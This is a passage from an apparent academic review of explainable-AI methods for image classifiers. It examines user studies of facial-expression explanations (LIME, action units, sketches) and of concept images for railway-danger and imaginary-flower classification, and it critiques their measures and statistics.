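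Facial action units describe movements, and the same movement can accompany different emotions. A table in *Interpretable Multimodal Classification with Linear Discriminant Tree Ensembles* (2026) lists a lowered brow under sadness, anger and fear, and raised cheeks under both happiness and sadness. Both the classifier and a person reading its explanation therefore have to combine several units to identify an emotion.

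Faces also share a layout, which makes global explanations easier to build. Software can align thousands of faces by the eyes and mouth and average their saliency maps, whereas averaging the maps of scenes without a shared layout, such as playgrounds and funerals, would produce a blur. Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024) used a global method to make heat maps for twelve networks trained on six expressions, then compared the maps with the facial regions that Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen describe. That comparison measures how well the networks match that psychological description, but not whether people understand the networks. Experiments that test people's understanding have mostly used local explanations.

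### Two studies from 2022

*Unraveling ML models of emotion with NOVA* (Heimerl, Weitz and colleagues, 2022) studied what 53 people with little or no experience of machine learning believed about a facial classifier. NOVA is a program for labelling recordings of people's behaviour. Its classifier chose between anger, disgust, happiness, sadness and a neutral expression. Participants browsed 254 pictures with the classifier's labels and had five minutes to find wrong labels and five to find correct ones. One group saw only the pictures and labels, another also saw the classifier's confidence in each label, a third also saw LIME explanations, and a fourth saw both additions. Everyone then explained in their own words why the classifier had been right or wrong.

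Participants without LIME mostly described how they read faces themselves. For happiness they mentioned upturned mouth corners and visible teeth, and some just said that the label matched their own opinion. Seeing the confidence values did not change this. Participants with LIME referred to the highlighted regions instead. In one picture that the classifier correctly labelled "happy", LIME highlighted the background, and only people in the two LIME groups mentioned this as a problem. Yet all four groups were about equally sure of their explanations, with overall averages of 5.09 out of 7 for correct labels and 5.03 for wrong ones.

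Heimerl and colleagues conclude that LIME helped people form more correct mental models of how the classifier works. This is plausible, but participants did not have to predict a label, and an answer that repeats what LIME highlights is correct only if LIME is faithful to the classifier. Participants with LIME also invented reasons that LIME could not have shown them, such as the sharpness or exposure of the image. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or mental workload.

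The researchers also asked participants to mark the regions of five faces that mattered to them. People marked the eyes and mouth, while LIME's regions were larger. Heimerl and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier uses the face more holistically than people do. However, LIME highlights whole patches, so the size of its regions may partly reflect that of the patches.

In the other study, *Comparing Approaches for Explaining DNN-Based Facial Expression Classifications*, ter Burg and Kaya (2022) trained two networks and compared explanations of their classifications. One was a convolutional network, and the other received up to 40 measurements of the face, such as the width of the mouth and the slope of each eyebrow. For the second network, they used SHAP to calculate how much each measurement contributed to its classifications, and presented the result in pictures and text. This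 network reached 79.4 percent accuracy with separate versions for three head positions.

Ter Burg and Kaya report that their explanations of the second network increased people's understanding of it, and that people preferred them to the explanations of the convolutional network. But the survey measured understanding by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "The output representations help me understand how the model works", so it shows only that people felt they understood. The comparison also changed both the network and the kind of explanation, so it can't show how well each kind would work for the same network.

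### Action units as text and pictures

In *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) kept the classifier constant and asked people to predict its labels. Their system, DEFAULTS, explains a convolutional network that assigns faces to one of eight emotions. A second network uses activations from the end of the first network and its eight emotion scores to classify each of 15 action units as active or inactive. The text explanation lists the active units, such as "inner brow raised, lips parted, nose wrinkled". For the visual explanation, the software finds the points on the face that belong to those units and draws contours between them to form a mask of the relevant regions.

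In the 2024 game study by Nahulanthran and colleagues, the action units fed into the rules that determined the emotion, so they were part of the decision. In DEFAULTS, the classifier predicts the emotion before the second network lists any units. Because the second network also receives the emotion scores, it may learn to list the units that usually go with the predicted emotion. If the classifier labelled a yawn as surprise, the text might list raised brows that the face doesn't have. Such a list would help people guess the label but wouldn't explain why the classifier chose it.

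The experiment had 280 participants, 40 in each of seven groups. One group saw no explanations. Each of the others saw one kind of local explanation: LIME, SHAP, a map of the gradient for each pixel, or action units as pictures, as text, or as both. In training, everyone saw 14 photographs with the correct emotion and the classifier's label, which was wrong for half of them. The test used 28 new photographs of unposed faces, and the classifier had again mislabelled half. For each one, participants said which emotion the face showed and which emotion the classifier would choose, with the explanation still visible. Someone who assumed that the classifier was always right would predict at most 14 of the 28 labels correctly.

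The table shows whether each group did significantly better than the group with no explanation.

| Explanation | Predicting the classifier's label | Appropriate trust |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | No | No |
| SHAP | No | No |
| Gradient map | No | No |
| Action units as pictures | No | Yes |
| Action units as text | Yes | Yes |
| Action units as text and pictures | Yes | Yes |

The text helped substantially. The published test statistics imply that the type of explanation accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in prediction scores among the three action-unit groups and the group with no explanation. Among the picture-only groups and the group with no explanation, it accounted for about 4 percent, and the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

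People who saw text and pictures also predicted better than people who saw only the action-unit pictures. Nahulanthran and colleagues say that the combination was better than either form alone, but they report no significant advantage over text alone.

A likely reason is that the text describes a movement, as the researchers note, while the static mask shows only where it happened. They plan to try animated masks.

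In this study, "appropriate trust" was a score out of 28. Participants earned a point if they expected the classifier to agree with their own answer on a photograph it had labelled correctly, or to disagree on one it had mislabelled. Always expecting agreement would therefore earn 14 points, as would always expecting disagreement.

People who saw action units as pictures scored higher on this measure than the groups given LIME, SHAP, gradient maps or no explanation, although they were no better at predicting labels. The mask apparently helped them notice that the classifier was about to make a mistake, but not what the mistake would be. For example, a person looking at a broad smile might see only the brows highlighted and suspect that the classifier was wrong.

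However, participants can score even when both of their answers are wrong. For example, if the classifier labels a frightened face "surprise", a participant who thinks the face is sad and predicts "anger" earns a point. The measure also doesn't capture trust as an attitude, and the groups' ratings of their own trust did not differ significantly. The result is better described as an improvement in anticipating errors.

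### From a decision to a sketch

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) explains a facial classifier with a line drawing of the face. The drawing is meant to show where the classifier found its evidence and what that evidence looks like, such as a wrinkle beside the nose.

The classifier is a concept bottleneck model, so it first predicts action units and then computes the expression from them. Grad-CAM makes a saliency map for each unit, and a weight records how much that unit counts towards the label. The software extracts fine lines from the photograph and gives priority to those in the important regions. It then places 24 curved strokes along these lines and adjusts them in 1,000 steps to make the following quantity as small as possible:

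L = −cos(s, x) − 0.1 cos(s, y) + 0.01 κ

CLIP converts the sketch, the photograph and the label's name into the vectors s, x and y. The cosine of two vectors is larger when they are more alike, and κ measures how sharply the strokes bend. The adjustment therefore favours smooth strokes that resemble both the photograph and the label. The process takes about ten seconds per picture.

The term for the label could make a sketch misleading, because a "sad" output from the classifier can lead the software to draw the mouth sadder than it is in the photograph. The software ignores this term in the last 30 percent of the steps, but by then the term has already influenced the drawing. Zhang and colleagues describe their sketches as rationalisations, meaning plausible accounts produced partly outside the original model. They also call the sketches faithful, but their computer tests mainly measured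 how closely the sketches matched the photograph, the label and the action units.

The classifier was 82 percent accurate, measured against labels from another program. It was less reliable on the action units, with an average F1 score of 59.9 percent, so some sketches probably emphasise movements that aren't there.

In interviews with 19 people aged 19 to 25, participants found saliency maps unhelpful when they could not see the photograph underneath. The sketches made some of them notice details they had missed, such as wrinkles around the nose in a disgusted face. Others found the paler strokes distracting or missed the direction of the person's gaze.

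A larger experiment tested how much people could take in at a glance. The researchers recruited 466 people online, and 176 passed a screening test on recognising expressions, action units and the different kinds of picture. Each participant completed 72 trials. In each one, a picture appeared for 33.3, 66.7, 100, 133.3 or 166.7 milliseconds, with random lines shown before and after it. Participants then chose one of six expressions and up to three action units. The pictures were of six kinds:

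- the original photograph
- a Grad-CAM map without the photograph
- the photograph with the less important regions masked
- an outline of the main facial features
- a sketch by CLIPasso, an earlier program that doesn't use the classifier's action units
- a SketchXplain sketch.

At 33.3 milliseconds, people's answers matched the classifier's label more often with SketchXplain or the outline than with the photograph, which may contain too much detail to take in so quickly. With more time, the photograph became the best of the six. At every duration above 33.3 milliseconds, SketchXplain conveyed action units better than the other drawings and the maps. The Grad-CAM maps did worst, and extra time did not help people read the expression from them. This was a hard test for the maps, since users normally see them over the photograph.

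These results apply to quick impressions. In a preliminary study with 80 people and display times up to 500 milliseconds, performance did not change significantly beyond 166.7 milliseconds. But half a second is still short, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may shrink when people have time to think. They also excluded 62 percent of their recruits, so less capable viewers might benefit less from the sketches.

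Participants had to recognise the expression in the picture, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is different from predicting the classifier's output. The experiment therefore does not measure how well people understand the classifier. The software traces the outline from points on the face, without using any information about why the classifier chose its label, yet participants did better with the outline than with the photograph at the shortest duration. People can recognise a happy face in a drawing, and if the classifier's label is also "happy", their answer matches it. To test understanding, the researchers would need to include faces that the classifier had mislabelled and ask participants to predict its label.

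### "Raised cheeks, therefore happy"

Suppose a classifier labels a wedding photograph "happy" because of the flowers behind the couple, much as the NOVA classifier seemed to rely on the background. DEFAULTS would still list facial movements, such as "cheeks raised, lip corners up", because its 15 action units include nothing else. Most people would accept that explanation because they would give the same reason themselves. SketchXplain would probably also draw the smile, because its training penalises saliency maps that stray from the relevant part of the face.

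LIME can highlight the flowers. It did not significantly improve people's predictions in the 2025 experiment, but it did reveal the suspicious background in NOVA. These results are compatible because action-unit text helps people when the label goes with a recognisable expression, while a method without a fixed vocabulary, such as LIME, can highlight evidence that nobody thought to list. An experiment in which people only read expressions would favour the text and miss this advantage.

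Making the classifier decide through action units does not fully solve the problem. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), which examines bird classifiers, warns that a network may predict "curved beak" from other signs of the species instead of the beak. A facial classifier could similarly compute its score for "cheeks raised" from visible teeth or a party hat. The explanation would then correctly attribute the emotion label to that score, even though the score did not depend on the cheeks.

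Checking an explanation only against the face does not show whether it describes what the model used. *TAG* (2026) instructs judges to check whether a model's written reasoning about expressions refers to visible facial cues and is anatomically precise. "Cheeks raised" could get full marks for any smiling face, even if the model had not used the cheeks.

People's beliefs can also keep them from noticing differences between groups. *Analysis of Gender Differences in Facial Expression Recognition Based on Deep Learning* (Manresa-Yee, Ramis and Buades, 2023) found that the facial regions important to a network can differ by gender for some expressions, such as disgust. Someone who expects a wrinkled nose to matter equally for everyone might accept the same explanation for a man and a woman and miss the difference.

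Researchers could ask people to predict how the classifier would label a smiling person at a graveside and a blank-faced guest at a birthday party. The face and the background suggest different labels in these images, so the predictions would show whether people understand the classifier or are repeating their own beliefs.

How far these findings apply to more abstract categories depends on their causes. People would probably still assume that a classifier shares their own reasons, since a deserted playground gives viewers many reasons to feel sad. Text might also keep its advantage, because "dim light" is more specific than a red patch over the sky. With faces, however, people can work out the label from the text because they already know that a wrinkled nose suggests disgust. "Dim light, empty ground" could suggest sadness, fear, awe or contentment, so a reader would have to learn which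 of these the classifier associates with it.

None of the three experiments with NOVA, DEFAULTS and SketchXplain gave participants a global explanation that could teach them such an association. Participants had to generalise from individual faces, using what they already knew about expressions. Those in the rapid-viewing experiment also had a reference showing which action units go with which expressions, but it did not describe how the classifier decides. For the playground, researchers could repeat the 2025 experiment with short texts about light, objects and the absence of people, and add a group that first learns how often each of these goes with each label.

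## What people infer from explanations of an abstract category

Concept images are pictures that activate a classifier in much the same way as the image it has just labelled. A person who sees five of them has to work out what they have in common, then decide whether that is a good reason for the label. The closest tests of whether people can do this are two studies of railway safety, in which the category was danger, which is abstract but not an emotion. Both studies used a simulated AI, so the researchers made up its decisions and concept images. The main measure was a rating of how well the AI had done its job, and participants never had to predict its answers.

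### From five pictures to a rule

Suppose an AI labels a photograph of a person walking on railway tracks "dangerous". All five concept images show people on tracks, but one person is sitting, another is standing, and every picture comes from a different place. A viewer could reason as follows:

1. The concept images activate the AI much as the photograph does.
2. If the AI relies on a feature, pictures without that feature will usually activate it differently, so the feature should appear in all five.
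3. If the AI ignores a feature, that feature should vary from picture to picture.
4. The AI therefore relies on the person being on the tracks and ignores the action and the place.

This would be a good sign, because a person on the tracks is in danger whether sitting or standing. If all five pictures instead showed the same stretch of line, the viewer should suspect that the AI had learned to recognise a location. Müller and Klausing (2026) built their experiment in *When more precision is worse* on this principle.

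With a real classifier, a feature may appear in every concept image by accident. If half the pictures in a dataset show sunny weather and the AI ignores the weather, five concept images will all be sunny about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). If 90 percent are sunny, the figure is 59 percent. A viewer therefore needs to know how common a feature is in the dataset before concluding anything from its repetition. Such accidents also become more likely as the number of features grows. If the photograph has 20 independent features, each present in half the dataset and ignored by the AI, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one of them will appear in all five concept images.

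A feature that varies across a set of concept images may still matter to the classifier. Each set usually illustrates one filter or group of filters, and another part of the network may respond to that feature. Whether a feature varies also depends on how the viewer describes the images. Walking and standing are different actions, but people are upright in both, and the classifier may be using the upright posture.

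### Five kinds of concept images

*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) tested whether people value an AI that ignores unimportant details. The 33 participants had no professional railway experience. A seven-minute video explained concept images using the example of recognising a dog. It also told participants that they could base their ratings on the AI's decision, on how well the concept images matched the photograph, or on both in any proportion.

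Each participant then judged 60 photographs of people near railway tracks in six situations, such as walking towards the tracks or sitting on a platform bench. They first said whether the AI's decision, "dangerous" or "not dangerous", was correct. Next they saw the regions the AI had supposedly used and five snippets from other pictures, and rated the AI from 0 to 100. Finally, they wrote a short label for what the snippets showed and gave a reason for their rating.

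The table describes the five types of snippet sets for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks and gives each type's average rating across all six situations. The agreement and disagreement columns average the ratings for "dangerous" and "not dangerous".

| Type | What the five snippets show | All ratings | Participant agreed with the decision | Participant disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
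| Precise | People walking on tracks | 63 | 89 | 37 |
| Generalising | People doing various things on tracks | 55 | 77 | 32 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 57 | 78 | 35 |
| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside, across or away from tracks | 40 | 57 | 22 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes, with no tracks | 32 | 47 | 16 |

Müller expected generalising snippets to score as high as precise ones, because they suggest that the AI has grasped what makes the situation dangerous. Müller also expected them to score higher than the other three types, including wrong-action snippets, which suggest a systematic mistake. Snippet type had a large effect (F = 91.1, p < 0.001), but the results only partly matched these predictions. Generalising snippets scored higher than wrong-relation and irrelevant ones, but eight points lower than precise ones (p < 0.001) and about the same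 as wrong-action ones (p > 0.9).

The ratings also depended on whether participants agreed with the AI's answer, and this mattered more than the explanation. Averaged over the five types, participants gave the AI 70 points when they agreed with it and 29 when they didn't. An AI that seemed to look only at clothing but gave an answer they accepted scored higher than one with precise snippets and an answer they rejected. When they disagreed with the AI, they no longer rated precise, generalising and wrong-action snippets differently.

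The short labels are better evidence of what people took from the snippets. If people described what stays constant, they should mention the action when all five snippets show the same one and omit it when the actions differ. For precise snippets, 56 percent of labels mentioned an action. Wrong-action and wrong-relation snippets also repeated one action five times, but only 35 and 37 percent of their labels mentioned an action, no more than the 37 percent for generalising snippets. For wrong-relation snippets, 87 percent of labels mentioned the person's relation to the tracks, even though it varied. People seem to have described what they considered important, whether or not it was constant. However, short labels leave out a lot, and "person near tracks" may be true of all five snippets even when the person's exact position differs.

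Müller offers three explanations for the low ratings of generalising snippets. Participants may not have noticed the actions, which fits the labels. They may have noticed them but thought the AI's job was to find pictures as similar as possible, so that any variety looked like a failure. Or the precise snippets may already have had the right amount of variety, since they showed different people in different clothes and places. Müller argues that participants did notice variety because they often criticised snippets for being too different from one another, but this is weak support, since only 4.2 percent of their reasons included such comments. In a later conference abstract, *The Trade-off Between Precision and Robustness in Explainable AI*, Müller leans towards the second explanation and suggests that people expect AI systems to be as precise as possible.

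Participants may also have been right to mark the AI down. Train drivers pay attention to what people near the tracks are doing, because someone striding across will probably be gone before the train arrives and someone sitting there may not be. An AI that ignores the action therefore misses useful information. Several of the generalising sets also varied things other than the action. For a person looking away from the train, for example, some snippets showed people whose view was blocked. A clearer test would need a feature unrelated to danger.

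### A background that never changes

Müller and Klausing chose the background as that feature. All their photographs came from a railway testing facility, so the backgrounds differed only in appearance. The other three features were the person's distance from the tracks (less or more than a metre), direction (turned towards or away from the tracks) and action (walking or something else).

For each feature, either all five concept images matched the photograph ("same") or only two or three did ("varied"). The four features gave 16 combinations, each of which appeared eight times, half with the decision "dangerous" and half with "not dangerous", for 128 stimuli. The 59 participants again judged the decision and then rated the AI from 0 to 100.

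The instructions went further than in the first study. A video warned participants that concept images too similar to the photograph raised doubts about whether the AI would recognise other pictures. Anyone who applied this warning should have given lower ratings when the background never changed.

| Feature | Rating when the same | Rating when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
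| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants preferred sameness in all three relevant features (p < 0.001 for each), most strongly for distance. They showed no significant preference for the background (p = 0.10). Because that average could have hidden two opposing groups, Müller and Klausing counted how many people's scores for the repeated and varied backgrounds differed by at least five points. By that measure, 14 people preferred the repeated background, five preferred the varied one, and 40 had no preference. So most people didn't treat the repetition as a fault, even though they had just been warned about it.

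Participants rewarded the repeated background when the distance varied but the action stayed the same. Müller and Klausing conclude that people are indifferent to overfitting, in which an AI uses irrelevant features as well as relevant ones, and even encourage shortcut learning, in which it uses only the irrelevant ones.

The claim about overfitting fits the data well. When distance, direction and action were all the same, ratings did not depend on the background (p = 0.70). The claim that participants encouraged shortcuts is less secure, and it is safer to say only that they did not penalise them. Participants showed no significant preference in the clearest case of a shortcut, where the AI keeps only the background and everything relevant varies. In both combinations where the preference was significant, the AI still seemed to use the person's action. An analysis with five factors also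 tests 31 effects, so one or two should fall below p = 0.05 by chance, and the two most complex interactions behind this claim had p values of 0.046 and 0.039.

These results differ from those of the CRP experiment, in which concept images helped people detect that a classifier relied on a black border, but the tasks also differed. Participants in the CRP experiment knew which feature to look for and had to say whether it had influenced the decision. In the railway pictures, the background surrounded the person in every image, and viewers had to compare five complete scenes to see that it repeated. Even so, the exact repetition made this an easy case. Müller and Klausing point out that a real AI might show only rural scenes, or only sunny ones, which is harder to notice.

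### What else the ratings could mean

A participant who gives the AI 55 points whether or not the background repeats may have missed the repetition. Or they may have noticed it, correctly inferred that the AI used the background, and still decided that the AI had done its job because the answer was right. We can't tell which happened from their answer to "How well has the AI done its job?"

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants judged whether a feature matters for danger because that is easier than judging what an AI represents internally. Psychologists call replacing a hard question with an easier one substitution. Someone answering the easier question would look at the distance and ignore the background, which would produce the pattern in the table. Müller and Klausing cite a similar result from Müller's *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*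 (2025). Participants in that study knew that the system could detect people but not assess danger, yet they rated it lower when the people it missed were in danger.

Two other interpretations assume that participants did notice the background. They may have wanted at least something to match, so a familiar scene made up for a wrong distance. Or they may have applied habits from explanations between people. Someone pointing out one difference between two situations will usually keep everything else the same, so a constant background can seem like a considerate way to explain. Müller and Klausing regard this second idea as highly speculative, but it has some support in their data, because participants reacted more strongly to differences in direction when the background stayed the same.

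Each interpretation calls for a different fix. People who overlook the repetition need help comparing the pictures, such as the note "same location in all five". People who notice it but think similarity is always good need a better explanation of why it can be a problem, although the video was already meant to provide one. If people understood everything and simply rated the answer, only the question needs to change.

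Forward simulation would help to tell them apart. After seeing five concept images from the same stretch of railway line, participants could predict the AI's answer for a person standing on the tracks somewhere else. Those who had inferred that the AI relied on the location would expect it to make mistakes there. Those who had overlooked the repetition, or had only asked themselves what is dangerous, would expect it to answer "dangerous". This would separate what participants inferred about the AI from how they rated it.

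### Explanations that do the generalising for the reader

An explanation can also leave out irrelevant details, so that people don't have to notice that those details vary. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested this with written rules about imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Unlike the railway studies, theirs measured whether people could classify new cases.

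In one of Saribatur and colleagues' examples, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it grows in water or in mud. If every flower in the set has spiky leaves, the spikes don't help tell scented flowers from unscented ones, so the explanation can drop them, which the researchers call removal. Since water and mud lead to the same conclusion, the explanation can also merge them into "water or mud", which the researchers call clustering.

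A simplification is safe only if it never changes the outcome. Let P be the rules, F the facts about one flower, AS the conclusions that follow from them, and m the simplification. For every flower in the set, the following must hold:

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

In other words, simplifying the conclusions has to give the same result as drawing conclusions from the simplified rules and facts.

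Participants first saw two positive examples from each domain with explanations, then classified six new ones without help. Nineteen people had full explanations, 19 had clustered ones, 15 had explanations with irrelevant details removed, and 44 had both simplifications. These groups add up to 97 people, but Saribatur and colleagues report a total of 99. The clustering group (p = 0.009) and the group with both simplifications (p = 0.016) were more accurate than the group with full explanations, but the group with removal alone was not. The group with both simplifications was also faster than the groups with full or clustered explanations.

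Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal saves effort, but their evidence is weaker than these conclusions suggest. The accuracy comparisons appear not to be corrected for multiple comparisons, and with six possible pairs of groups, a strict correction would require p values below about 0.008. The claim about removal depends on the group that had both simplifications, since they report no significant gain in speed for removal alone. Clustering may also have helped because the clustered explanation contains more of the rule, as well as being better organised. A person who reads "water or mud" learns that both habitats count, which a person who reads only "water" does not.

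Even so, the experiment points to a weakness in the railway studies. People given simplified explanations performed better, but they were not significantly more confident and did not rate their explanations as more useful. If ratings don't always reflect better performance, participants in the railway studies may have learned more from generalising snippets than their ratings suggest. Nobody has tested this, because those participants never had to classify anything on the AI's behalf.

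The rule about constant features needs a condition, because repetition is evidence only if the feature is less common in the rest of the dataset. All the flowers have spiky leaves, with or without a scent, so the leaves cannot distinguish scented flowers from unscented ones. If every photograph of a railway line contains tracks, tracks in five concept images would be equally uninformative. An interface should therefore also show pictures that do not activate the AI in the same way.

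Written explanations can make this contrast explicit, but they need named features and stated rules. Saribatur and colleagues had these, but a trained network does not supply them, so software would first have to discover what the network's concept images have in common. Müller proposes the more modest step of adding a phrase such as "being on tracks" to the snippets. This could show viewers that the variety in the actions is deliberate, but a wrong phrase would also persuade them of this.

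### Concept images of a playground

None of these studies used emotion labels, so applying the inference to the playground photograph is an extrapolation that nobody has tested. Suppose a user sees one of two sets of concept images for the label "sad":

- **Set A:** a bus stop, a harbour, a hotel corridor, a car park and a beach, all dimly lit and without people
- **Set B:** five playgrounds, some in bright sunshine and some full of children

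Set A suggests that the classifier relies on dim light, the absence of people, or both, but not on the swings. Set B suggests that it relies on the playground equipment and ignores the light and the children. A classifier with Set B would probably label a cheerful school playground "sad" too, which is a reason to distrust it.

If people judge these sets as they judged the railway pictures, some will prefer Set B because playgrounds look more like the photograph than a harbour does. Others may prefer Set A because dim, deserted places seem sad to them. That would lead them to the better classifier, but they would be making the same substitution as before, rating how sad the pictures are instead of what the classifier uses. They could go wrong if the classifier relied on something else, such as a blue tint that every picture in Set A also had.

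The railway studies also had the advantage that nearly everyone agrees distance from the tracks matters for danger and scenery at the test site does not. With "sad", it is unclear which features should stay constant. One viewer may consider a playground irrelevant, while another may find the image sad only because the playground evokes a childhood that is over. Both viewers can still infer which features the classifier uses, but they may disagree about whether it should use them.
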